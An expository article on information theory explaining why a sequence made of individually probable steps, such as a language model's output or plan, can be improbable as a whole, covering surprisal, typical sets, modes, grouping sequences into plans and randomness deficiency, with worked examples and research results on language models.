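# Why plans made of individually probable steps can be improbable as wholes

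## Step probability, sequence probability and the question at issue

The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities of each choice given all the earlier ones. Since no factor exceeds 1, the product usually shrinks as the sequence grows. A text, a chess game or a plan of action can therefore consist of likely steps and still, as a whole, be one that its source would almost never produce. Such a sequence can also be ordinary, because nearly every long sequence has a tiny probability. The step probabilities alone do not distinguish these two cases. The tools for doing so come mostly from information theory, the mathematical study of messages and the uncertainty about them.

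The problem arises in practice when developers train a language model on human text and then train it further to do well at some task. They may find that every word of the new model's output was likely under the original model, but this does not show that the original model would ever have written the complete output.

### Sources, models and policies

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a source of messages as a process that produces symbols one at a time, with probabilities that generally depend on the preceding symbols. His examples include written English, German and Chinese. A chess player also fits this description, with moves in place of letters.

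A language model is a source of this kind that runs on a computer. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example in which the model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats this with the longer text.

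Developers first train such a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model, written p below. Its probabilities approximate how people continue a text, so it can serve as a standard of what is ordinary. Further training usually follows. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) studies a version in which automatic correctness checks supply the score. A policy, written π, is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next step, so the retrained model is a policy and, strictly speaking, so is the base model.

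Retraining can leave a model uncertain at mostly the same positions. After training the base model Qwen3-14B in this way, Wang and colleagues marked the fifth of positions in the new model's answers where the next token was most uncertain. More than 86 percent of those positions were also in the most uncertain fifth for the base model. This overlap does not show how probable any complete answer would be under the base model.

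### From the steps to the whole

For a sequence x of T steps, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

and so on up to the last step, where the vertical bar means "given". In short form, p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | earlier steps). The rule holds for every source and does not assume that the steps are independent.

Each factor in a sequence's probability must be conditioned on all the steps before it. Shannon built a sample of imitation English in which each word depended only on the previous one, and part of it reads "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Any two neighbouring words there could appear together in a real sentence, yet the passage as a whole is nonsense. The word probabilities would fall much sooner if each were conditioned on all the preceding words instead of just the last one.

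*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calculates the probability of the sentence "I want English food" using a model that predicts each word from only the word before it. The model's probabilities come from questions that people asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. They are 0.25 for starting with "I", 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English", and 0.68 for ending after "food". Their product, 0.000031, is the probability of the whole sentence.

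Products of this sort soon become too small for a computer to represent, so programs work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The surprisal of a step is minus the logarithm of its probability, and by the chain rule the surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its steps:

−log p(x) = Σ −log p(xₜ | earlier steps)

Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, where one bit is the surprisal of one toss of a fair coin. Natural logarithms give it in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The five steps of the restaurant sentence have surprisals of 2.0, 1.6, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.6 bits, for a total of 15 bits, and the word "English" accounts for about two thirds of that total.

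Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's output. For one choice among several outcomes, it is −Σ p log p, summed over the outcomes. A race among eight equally good horses has an entropy of 3 bits. If the horses' chances are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, the entropy drops to 2 bits, because the favourite wins half the time. The entropy of a whole sequence is the average total surprisal over all the sequences the source might produce.

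Perplexity expresses the average surprisal per step as an equivalent number of equally likely options. It is 2 raised to that average in bits (or e raised to it in nats), which equals p(x) to the power −1/T. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, red, green and blue. If all three are equally likely, every text has a perplexity of 3. If red has probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, equivalent to a choice between slightly fewer than two equally likely words at each step.

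### What high step probabilities guarantee

If every step has the same probability, the whole is that probability raised to the power T.

| Probability of each step | Number of steps | Probability of the whole | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 1.5 bits |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 14.5 bits |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 290 bits |
| 0.5 | 80 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 80 bits |

Steps with a probability of about 0.99 occur in practice. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) ran an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* through the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that it gave each next token a probability of about 99 percent on average. They concluded that the model had memorised the passage. They added that random sampling would still be very unlikely to reproduce the excerpt, because a sample would be expected to depart from the text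 after only about 100 tokens.

More often an observer knows only that no step was very unlikely, say that each had a probability of at least δ under the base model. Then p(x) is at least δ^T, and the total surprisal is at most T × log(1/δ). Without further information this bound is the best possible, because a sequence whose steps all have probability exactly δ attains it.

The usefulness of the bound depends on T, which is now large. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model-access service OpenRouter, reports that the average request and response together exceeded 5,400 tokens by late 2025. Agents, which work through a task over many turns, write more. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the median output per task ranged from 3,000 tokens for one model to 20,000 for another. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026),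 agents built on Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 models generated an average of between 22,800 and 160,500 tokens per sample, depending on the model and dataset.

If every token must have a probability of at least δ = 0.1, a sequence of 3,000 tokens can have a probability as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. This rule keeps out gibberish, because at most ten tokens can meet the threshold at any one step. But it may admit as many as 10³⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, and it doesn't distinguish those the base model produces routinely from those it would practically never produce.

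Real steps also vary widely in how uncertain they are. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, so the next token there was nearly certain. It was above 0.672 at only a fifth of them. If the unit is the nat, 0.672 is roughly the uncertainty of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" were common at the uncertain positions, while the certain ones were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, in which the least uncertain 60 percent of tokens add almost nothing to the total entropy.

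The uncertain fifth of the tokens contributes at least 0.2 × 0.672, or about 0.13 nats per token averaged over the full answer, which is enough to make the whole answer improbable. If the same pattern holds throughout an answer of 20,000 tokens, the expected surprisal is at least about 2,700 nats, equivalent to a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰. Such an answer would still be typical of what the model writes.

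### Two senses of "improbable"

One objection is that if everyday output has a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰, a tiny probability cannot be evidence that anything is unusual.

The objection is correct about the number itself. Jurafsky and Martin describe three simple models, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The best of them had a perplexity of 109 on the test text. It therefore gave ordinary newspaper text a probability of about 109 to the power −1,500,000, a decimal that starts with about three million zeros. The lecture slides *Language Modeling with N-grams* quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 dismissed the "probability of a sentence" as an entirely useless notion.

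Comparing these numbers is more useful than looking at one alone. The worst of the three newspaper models had a perplexity of 962 on the same text, so the model with a perplexity of 109 predicts newspaper prose better. Likewise, an English sentence and a random shuffle of its words may both have tiny probabilities, but a competent model gives the sentence a far higher probability.

"Improbable" can mean that a sequence has a low probability, as almost every long sequence does. It can also mean that the sequence is of a kind its source seldom produces. Only the second meaning is relevant to whether a plan is unusual.

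An invented case shows the difference between the two senses. Suppose a long product review contains 80 places where the base model gives equal probability to two wordings, one slightly kinder to the product, and the 80 choices are independent. Each exact pattern of choices has a probability of 8 × 10⁻²⁵, so all patterns are equally improbable in the first sense. About 97 percent of the base model's reviews will contain between 31 and 49 of the kinder wordings. If a policy picks the kinder wording every time, none of its steps has a probability below 0.5 under the base model, and its total surprisal is 80 bits, the same as for any other pattern. Yet the base model would write a review with all 80 kinder wordings only about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

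Counting the kind wordings in the review shows the difference. The test is fair because a reader could have thought of it before seeing the review. If readers could define the category afterwards as "exactly this pattern", any pattern would seem extremely improbable, and the test would be worthless.

### The order of judgement

Someone who wants to know how ordinary a whole sequence is can take the questions in this order:

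1. Name the source. A text of 1,000 colour words, with the three colours in equal numbers, is normal output for the model that gives each colour a probability of one third. For the model that gives red 0.8, the same text carries about 2,320 bits of surprisal, while that model's own texts of this length carry about 920, give or take 40.

2. Compare the sequence with the source's typical output. Long samples nearly always have a surprisal close to the entropy, and information theorists call the sequences in that band the typical set.

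3. Fix what counts as the same plan. In the review, surprisal revealed nothing until someone grouped the patterns by the number of kind wordings. Grouping can also have the opposite effect, since a plan that people could word in countless ways may be common even though every single wording of it is rare.

4. Total the divergence. If a policy π produced the sequence, the relevant quantity is how much more probable π makes its own steps than the base model p does, on a logarithmic scale and summed over all T steps. The expected value of that sum is the KL divergence, D. The uniformly kind policy gains one bit at each of its 80 choices, so D is 80 bits, although no single choice looks suspicious.

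5. Ask whether anything selected the result. A kind of output that turns up once in 1,000 drafts is a surprise in a single draft. A person who generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the most striking one has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one such draft to choose from. Reinforcement learning also selects, by making the answers that score well more likely the next time.

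## Compare the sequence with typical sequences, not with the most probable one

We can judge whether a long sequence is ordinary by checking whether its surprisal falls in the narrow range where nearly all long samples from the same source fall. The most probable sequence, which statisticians call the mode, is a poor reference for long sequences because the source almost never produces it either.

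### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, heads is the more likely result of every flip, so the most probable sequence of 16 flips is all heads. The table compares this sequence with other outcomes.

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Its surprisal | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.010 | 6.6 bits | 1 | 1.0% |
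| 15 | 0.0033 | 8.2 bits | 16 | 5.3% |
| 14 | 0.0011 | 9.8 bits | 120 | 13.4% |
| 13 | 0.00037 | 11.4 bits | 560 | 20.8% |
| 12 | 0.00012 | 13.0 bits | 1,820 | 22.5% |
| 11 | 0.000041 | 14.6 bits | 4,368 | 18.0% |
| 10 | 0.000014 | 16.1 bits | 8,008 | 11.0% |
| 8 | 0.0000015 | 19.3 bits | 12,870 | 2.0% |

When a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads is flipped 16 times, all heads is 81 times as probable as any particular sequence with twelve heads. But there are 1,820 sequences with twelve heads, so 22.5 percent of trials produce twelve heads and only 1 percent produce all heads.

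The gap grows with longer runs. In 100 flips, the probability of all heads is 3 × 10⁻¹³. The average run has 75 heads, with a standard deviation of about 4, and about 95 percent of runs have between 67 and 83. All heads is still the most probable single sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads.

The all-heads run is odd because it has no tails, when the coin normally lands tails once in every four flips. Checking the flips one at a time wouldn't reveal this, since each flip had the most likely result.

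A run can also be atypical by being too improbable. Suppose a source chooses between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, and a run takes the 0.3 option every time. One such choice is unremarkable, but ten in a row have a probability of about six in a million, and 100 in a row about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. The 100-step run has a surprisal of 174 bits, whereas runs from the source usually have about 88, give or take 6. A run that always takes the 0.7 option has only 51 bits, which is also far outside the usual range. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses the same split for 20 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The probability of all heads is 0.08 percent, while the probability of 13, 14 or 15 heads is 53 percent.

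### Why long samples have nearly the same surprisal

The surprisal of a single flip of the 3/4 coin is a random number, 0.415 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails. Its expected value is the entropy, H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. The surprisal of T flips is the sum of T independent numbers of this kind. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution is very likely to be close to the expected value. As T grows, it follows that

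−(1/T) log₂ p(x) → H

with a probability that approaches 1. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property, and *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (2025) derives it in the same few steps. "Equipartition" refers to the fact that the sequences which actually occur share the probability almost equally, each having a probability of roughly 2 to the power −TH.

The surprisal of one flip has a standard deviation of 0.69 bits, and the average over T flips has a standard deviation of 0.69/√T bits. The average is therefore 0.811 ± 0.069 bits at 100 flips and 0.811 ± 0.007 bits at 10,000 flips.

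The typical set consists of the sequences whose average surprisal is within some small margin ε of the entropy:

| −(1/T) log₂ p(x) − H | < ε

Each sequence in the typical set has a probability of at least 2 to the power −T(H + ε), and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the set has at most 2 to the power T(H + ε) members. For large T, the set has nearly all the probability and no member has more than 2 to the power −T(H − ε), which gives a similar lower bound. The set therefore has about 2 to the power TH members, as *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) states for a biased coin. This is usually a small fraction of all possible sequences. For the 3/4 coin, only about one in 2,300 of all possible runs of 100 flips has 67 to 83 heads, but together these runs have about 95 percent of the probability.

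Mudireddy and colleagues call a sequence outside the set over-typical if its surprisal is clearly too low and under-typical if it is clearly too high. All heads is over-typical, and the run that always takes the 0.3 option is under-typical. "Typical" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", to separate plausibility from truth. But in the information-theoretic sense, a long text can be too probable to be typical.

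The mode moves further from the typical set as sequences get longer. For the coin, the mode's surprisal is 0.396 bits per flip below the entropy, so the total gap grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation of total surprisal grows only with the square root of T. All heads is 2.3 standard deviations below the average surprisal at 16 flips, 5.8 at 100 and 58 at 10,000. This doesn't happen when all of a source's options are equally likely, as with a fair coin, because every sequence of a given length then has the same surprisal and is both a mode and typical.

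### A version for language models

The derivation above assumed that every step is an independent draw from one distribution. A language model's steps are neither independent nor equally uncertain.

Information theorists have extended the property to many sources with dependent steps, but the standard extension requires a stationary and ergodic source. A source is stationary if its rule for the next step depends on the preceding steps and not on the position. It is ergodic if you can learn all its statistics from a single long enough sample. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) point out in *LLM Probability Concentration* that text generation by language models meets neither condition.

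Their measurements also show why a single entropy per token would be a poor reference. They sampled text from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and expressed the average entropy as an effective number of possible next tokens. This number often fell as the text went on, and it was roughly two to five times as high for base models as for instruction-tuned versions. At the start of the output, the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. A text can therefore be typical of the instruction-tuned model but have a surprisal far from what is typical for the base model.

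Mudireddy and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the reference value from the text itself. Their comparison requires a model whose token probabilities are available, and it works as follows:

1. At each position, record the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, given the actual text up to that point.
2. Find the surprisal of the token that actually came next, and average this over the T positions. The result is the log-perplexity, l.
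3. Find the entropy of the probabilities at each position, and average this too. Call the result h.
4. Find the variance of the surprisal at each position, which is Σ p (log₂ p)² − H², with H the entropy at that position. Add up the variances, take the square root and divide by T. The result is the standard deviation, λ.
5. Compare l with h. For a text that the model generated, l should usually be within about 2λ of h. A text with l well below this range is over-typical, and one with l well above it is under-typical.

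This works without stationarity because, whatever came before, the expected surprisal of the next token equals the entropy of its distribution. The error at each position, surprisal minus entropy, therefore has an expected value of zero. The errors at two positions may depend on each other, but they are uncorrelated, because given all the text before the later position, the earlier error is fixed and the later one still averages zero, so their product averages zero. The variance of the summed errors is therefore the sum of their variances. If no surprisal can exceed a limit G, the variance of the average error, l − h, is at most G²/T, which shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Such a limit exists if, for example, every token the model can produce has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰.

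Unlike the coin's typical sequences, typical texts in this version can have very different probabilities, because h varies from text to text. A boilerplate legal clause and a surreal poem can both be typical of a model, even if the poem has ten times the surprisal per token.

The numerical thresholds have weaker support than the convergence. Under Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity is more than α standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/α², or one in nine for α = 3. Mudireddy and colleagues apply the inequality with the λ of the text at hand and justify this step informally. But λ is itself random, and a source that became fully predictable as soon as its running total strayed by two standard deviations would break the bound. Language models aren't designed to behave like this, but it is safer to treat 2λ and 3λ as rules of thumb.

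The comparison is more sensitive for longer texts. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, an average entropy of 2 bits, and a standard deviation of 2 bits in the surprisal at each position. Then λ is 2/√1000, or 0.063 bits. A text with an average surprisal of 2.1 bits is 1.6λ above the reference and passes. At 2.3 bits it is 4.7λ above and fails, although its tokens are on average only about a fifth less probable than expected. In a text of 20 tokens, λ would be 0.45 bits, so the same 0.3-bit excess would be only about 0.7λ, too small to detect.

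### Results on GPT-2 and Llama

To test the theory, Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts of 512 tokens with OpenAI's early GPT-2 model, and texts of 1,024 and 10,240 tokens with Meta's more capable Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled each token from the 100 most likely. In all the results they show, the log-perplexity stayed within 2λ of the average entropy. Yang and colleagues found the same convergence in a related model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on several kinds of task. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) uses this property as a starting point for work on training methods.

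Mudireddy and colleagues then ran Llama on texts it had not generated. An article in *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro model both had a log-perplexity several λ above the average entropy, so both were clearly under-typical. The researchers report that a threshold of h + 3λ can separate Llama's own output from such texts at a length of about 1,000 tokens.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The calculation covers only 100 tokens at each position, with the actual next token swapped in if it was not among them, so it omits most of the entropy from rare tokens. Outside texts do contain rare tokens, and their log-perplexity includes the full surprisal of those tokens. Both effects push outside texts towards the under-typical side.

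Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* deviated the other way, with log-perplexity several λ below the average entropy, which makes them over-typical. Llama predicted the *Alice* excerpt at about 99 percent per token, and the average entropy there was only 0.11 bits.

The coin example shows how a text can be more predictable than the model's own probabilities imply. When a model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, the entropy is 0.081 bits, most of which comes from the rare token. The likely token has a surprisal of only 0.0145 bits. Over 1,000 such choices, the model's own samples would include the rare token about ten times, give or take three. The original text never includes it, just as the all-heads run never has a tail. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that an over-typical excerpt almost certainly comes from a book in the model's training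 data. Two famous novels are weak evidence for such a strong rule, but memorisation would produce an effect in this direction.

Ordinary human writing has a fairly stable surprisal too. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured 925 Reddit stories with a language model and found that as the stories got longer, their surprisal per token varied less from story to story and settled around a common value. But typical human text need not be typical of the model. Ahmed and Singh give a bound from earlier work that allows the gap between the surprisal of human text and that of the model's own samples to grow large over a long text, even if the model's divergence from human text is small per token. The typical set of a base model is therefore only an approximate standard for what people write.

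### The most probable text

From 2019 onwards, researchers working on text generation encountered the difference between the most probable sequence and typical sequences. Their models are now old, but their reasoning applies to any source of sequences.

Translation systems at the time tried to output the most probable translation, or mode. They used beam search, which builds the output from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, so it can miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower the probability of a translation, so the program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

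Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. For 51.8 percent of them, the most probable translation, or mode, was empty, consisting only of the marker that ends a text. For a larger model, it was empty for 25.8 percent. Nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens had an empty mode. Beam search with ten candidates missed the mode for 57.7 percent of the sentences and translated much better as a result. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious fault in the models.

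Much of this comes from multiplying many probabilities together. Suppose a model assigns the end marker a probability of one in 1,000 at the start, and assigns each of the 40 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.8. The good translation's probability is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013, so the empty translation is more than seven times as probable. Even so, only one in 1,000 samples would be empty on average.

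Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. On sentences resembling the training data, an empty translation appeared at least once for between 7 and 29 percent of inputs, depending on the language pair. For those inputs, it appeared about 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples. The distinct translations in each set of samples together covered on average between 16 and 58 percent of the probability, and less than 1 percent on harder Sinhala and Nepali texts. They concluded that the most probable translation is "essentially arbitrary" as a summary of the model. Random samples resembled human translations in length and word choice more closely than beam search output did.

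However, for every language pair, the translation quality of a single sample was lower on average than that of beam search output, so what a source typically produces may be worse than the best it can produce.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested open-ended writing by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents. They used several methods and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each.

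| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Surprisal per token | Passages that end in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 3.6 bits | 0.28% |
| Most likely token at each step | 1.50 | 0.6 bits | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 0.6 bits | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 4.5 bits | 0.22% |

Text that followed the most probable path had about a sixth of the surprisal of human text, and much of it was stuck in loops. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. They suspect that people naturally avoid the most probable text because they try not to state the obvious.

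The human passages also had less surprisal than the model's random samples. This is compatible with the *Harper's* result, where human prose had too much, because the two comparisons use different references. Holtzman and colleagues compared human text with separate model-written texts, in which one unlikely token often led to a confused passage. Mudireddy and colleagues compared the article's surprisal with the entropy of the model's predictions along that same article. Anyone who reports that a text is over- or under-typical should say which reference they used.

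*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) later showed that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. In its example, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Suppose a fraction of the training examples is instead split equally among ten bad outputs. Once that fraction exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, each bad output is more probable than any good abstract. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's mode will be bad, but the model will produce a bad output only once in a trillion samples.

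They also looked for modes in larger models. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of prompts with the base model LLaMA-7B, and for 16 and 7.7 percent with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained further on instructions and answers. Yoshida (2023) reports in his thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, that the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco mostly belong to prompts whose sampled answers have high surprisal. This fits the explanation, since such prompts have many possible answers, each with only a small share of the probability.

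Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model and a story model for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. The results were nearly always fluent when the length allowed a full sentence. They also describe a case in which the most probable output is better than any ordinary sample. If a source has a one in ten chance of misspelling each word, a 100-word story will contain about ten mistakes. The most probable story has no mistakes, although only about one story in 38,000 is free of them.

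*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, reports that software still commonly picks the most likely token at each step, although this often leads to repetitive and overly predictable text.

### Local typicality

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues object to using the classical typical set for language models. The theorem behind it requires an ergodic source, in which every symbol can always appear again later. A language model ends a text with an end marker, and nothing else can follow. If we treat the model as a process that repeats the end marker forever after finishing a text, that process is not ergodic.

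The objection applies to using a single fixed entropy for the whole source, but not to comparing l with h, which assumes nothing about what can follow what. A text adds no surprisal or entropy after its end marker. But because the text is finite, the convergence is never complete, and for short texts the size of λ matters more than the limit theorem.

Meister and colleagues propose a stricter condition, local typicality. A sequence is locally typical if, at every step, the surprisal is within ε of the entropy of that step's distribution. They were motivated by psycholinguistic studies suggesting that speakers avoid words that convey very much or very little information. When the researchers ran human text for three writing tasks through language models, the differences between surprisal and entropy clustered around zero. They turned the condition into a sampling rule that keeps the tokens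 whose surprisal is closest to the entropy.

The condition is a flawed test of whether a source could have produced a sequence, as the coin shows. Heads differs from the entropy by 0.4 bits and tails by 1.2 bits. If ε is 0.5 bits, only heads qualifies at each flip, so the only locally typical run is all heads. If ε is 0.3 bits, no run qualifies. Real samples contain surprising steps at roughly the rate the probabilities imply, so a rule that forbids them excludes the source's own output. Local typicality is better suited to its original purpose of generating readable text.

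### What passing the test leaves open

A long text far outside the expected range is atypical of the source, whether the reason is memorisation, a different author or a policy that behaves differently. A text inside the range may still be one the source would almost never write. Mudireddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the converse of their result.

One reason is that the reference value depends on the text. Suppose a base model receives a request for a cake recipe and, one time in a million, begins a ransom note instead. That opening adds 20 bits of surprisal, which raises the average over 1,000 tokens by 0.02 bits, well within the λ of 0.063 in the earlier example. From then on the model predicts the next word of a ransom note, and the rest can be typical of how it writes ransom notes. Loops pass the test in a similar way. Once a phrase has repeated often enough,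 each token is almost certain, so the surprisal and the entropy are both close to zero.

Averaging can also hide deviations that cancel out. A text whose first half is much too predictable and whose second half is much too surprising may have a normal log-perplexity overall. Running the comparison on separate passages would detect this, but it would also produce more false alarms as the number of passages grows.

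Checking passages separately does not help with the review that uses the kinder of two equally likely wordings 80 times. Its surprisal equals the entropy at every choice, so each passage looks typical.

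## Decide what counts as the same plan

The review that always uses the kinder wording looks odd only once a reader groups reviews by how kind they are. Plans need the same treatment, because people rarely care about one exact string of tokens. They care whether the writer booked a train or refused a request, and many different sequences do either of those things. A plan is therefore a set A of sequences, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

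p(A) = Σ p(x), over every sequence x in A

How unusual the plan is depends on p(A), and so on which sequences the reader puts into A.

### Summing over wordings

Suppose a writer could word a dinner plan in 10²⁰ ways, each with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the base model. A text with 67 places where either of two phrases would do has more than 10²⁰ versions. The probability of the plan is 10²⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. Each wording has a surprisal of 99.7 bits, but the plan has a surprisal of only 33.2 bits. The rest comes from the choice of wording. If a service received a billion requests for a dinner plan each day, this plan would appear about once every ten days, but any particular wording would practically never appear.

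Reciting a particular serial number is a plan with only one possible wording. If its probability is 10⁻²⁵, it is 100,000 times as probable as any single wording of the dinner plan, but the dinner plan as a whole is 10¹⁵ times more probable still. The probability of one wording gives a minimum for p(A), since a sum of probabilities can't be smaller than one of its terms, but it gives no useful maximum.

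Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated sums of this kind for memorised text in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and limited each next token to the 40 most likely. The probability of an exact continuation was 0.1431. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the three together totalled 0.3579. For some other passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, while the near-copies totalled more than 0.85.

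The sum has too many terms to add up in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Most of them contribute almost nothing, so Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to collect the probable ones and reported their sum as a lower bound. For one *Gatsby* passage, the bound reached 89 percent of the value estimated from 10,000 random samples, with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

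That works because a few versions of a memorised passage account for most of the probability. It would fail for the dinner plan, whose wordings are equally probable. Even if a search found a million of them, they would account for only one part in 10¹⁴ of the total probability.

### A typical sequence in a tiny class

Grouping can also reveal that a sequence that looks ordinary is strange. Suppose the coin that lands heads three times in four produces HHHT 25 times in a row. The sequence has 75 heads and 25 tails, so its surprisal is 75 × 0.415 + 25 × 2 = 81.1 bits, exactly the entropy of 100 flips. It therefore passes the test for typical sequences, even in passages of four flips.

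The same run belongs to many classes, and their probabilities differ enormously.

| Class that contains the run | Probability of the class |
|---|---|
| Between 67 and 83 heads | about 95% |
| Exactly 75 heads | 9.2% |
| No two tails in a row | 0.5% |
| No streak of more than three heads | 1 in 15 million |
| One block of four flips repeated 25 times, except all heads | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| This exact run | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ |

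The sequence looks normal if you only count heads, but its lack of a streak of ten or more heads is unusual, because 100 flips of this coin usually include at least one.

All runs of a fair coin of the same length are equally probable, so every run is typical and surprisal doesn't help distinguish them. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) contrasts 0000000000 with 1100010100, which is clearly the more realistic result of ten fair tosses.

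### Randomness deficiency

About 2.4 × 10²³ sequences of 100 coin flips have exactly 75 heads. HHHT repeated 25 times is one of them, and unlike nearly all the others, it can be described in a few words. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made this idea precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it.

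According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Kolmogorov at first called a member of a simple finite set random if its complexity was close to the logarithm of the set's size. Per Martin-Löf modified the definition so that the program receives the set as an input and doesn't have to spend bits on describing it. Leonid Levin later extended the theory to probability distributions in general. The resulting measure is the randomness deficiency, which is surprisal minus shortest description length:

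d(x) = −log₂ p(x) − K(x), where the program that prints x may use a description of the source p

For most runs of the coin, no program is much shorter than one that lists the flips in an efficient code. That list takes about as many bits as the surprisal, so the deficiency is close to zero. But if some programming language can express "repeat HHHT" in 30 bits, the deficiency of the patterned run is at least 81 − 30 = 51 bits. Similarly, if "always use the kinder wording" takes 30 bits, the review's deficiency is at least 50 bits.

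A source rarely produces sequences with a large deficiency, for the following reason:

1. Write programs so that none is the beginning of another. It follows that the sum of 2 to the power −K(x), over all sequences, is at most 1.
2. If a sequence has a deficiency of at least m bits, its probability p(x) is at most 2 to the power −m, times 2 to the power −K(x).
3. Add this up over all such sequences. Their total probability is at most 2 to the power −m.

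A deficiency of 51 bits or more should therefore occur at most once in about 2 × 10¹⁵ runs. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives a bound of the same form. It also explains that the simplest definition of complexity, which lacks a condition like the one in step 1, is too loose for an exact result.

The deficiency replaces an endless list of separate tests. *Algorithmic Chaos* explains that if the deficiency is small, the sequence has every simply described property that nearly all of the source's output has. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses the length of the longest streak as its example of such a property.

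No program can compute K(x) for every sequence. The value also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, but a shift of 20 bits would matter a lot for a run with a surprisal of 81. People can still find a description that works and count its bits. That count is an upper limit on K(x), which gives a lower limit on the deficiency. Finding a short description is therefore good evidence that a sequence is unusual, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

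### Classes that someone finds afterwards

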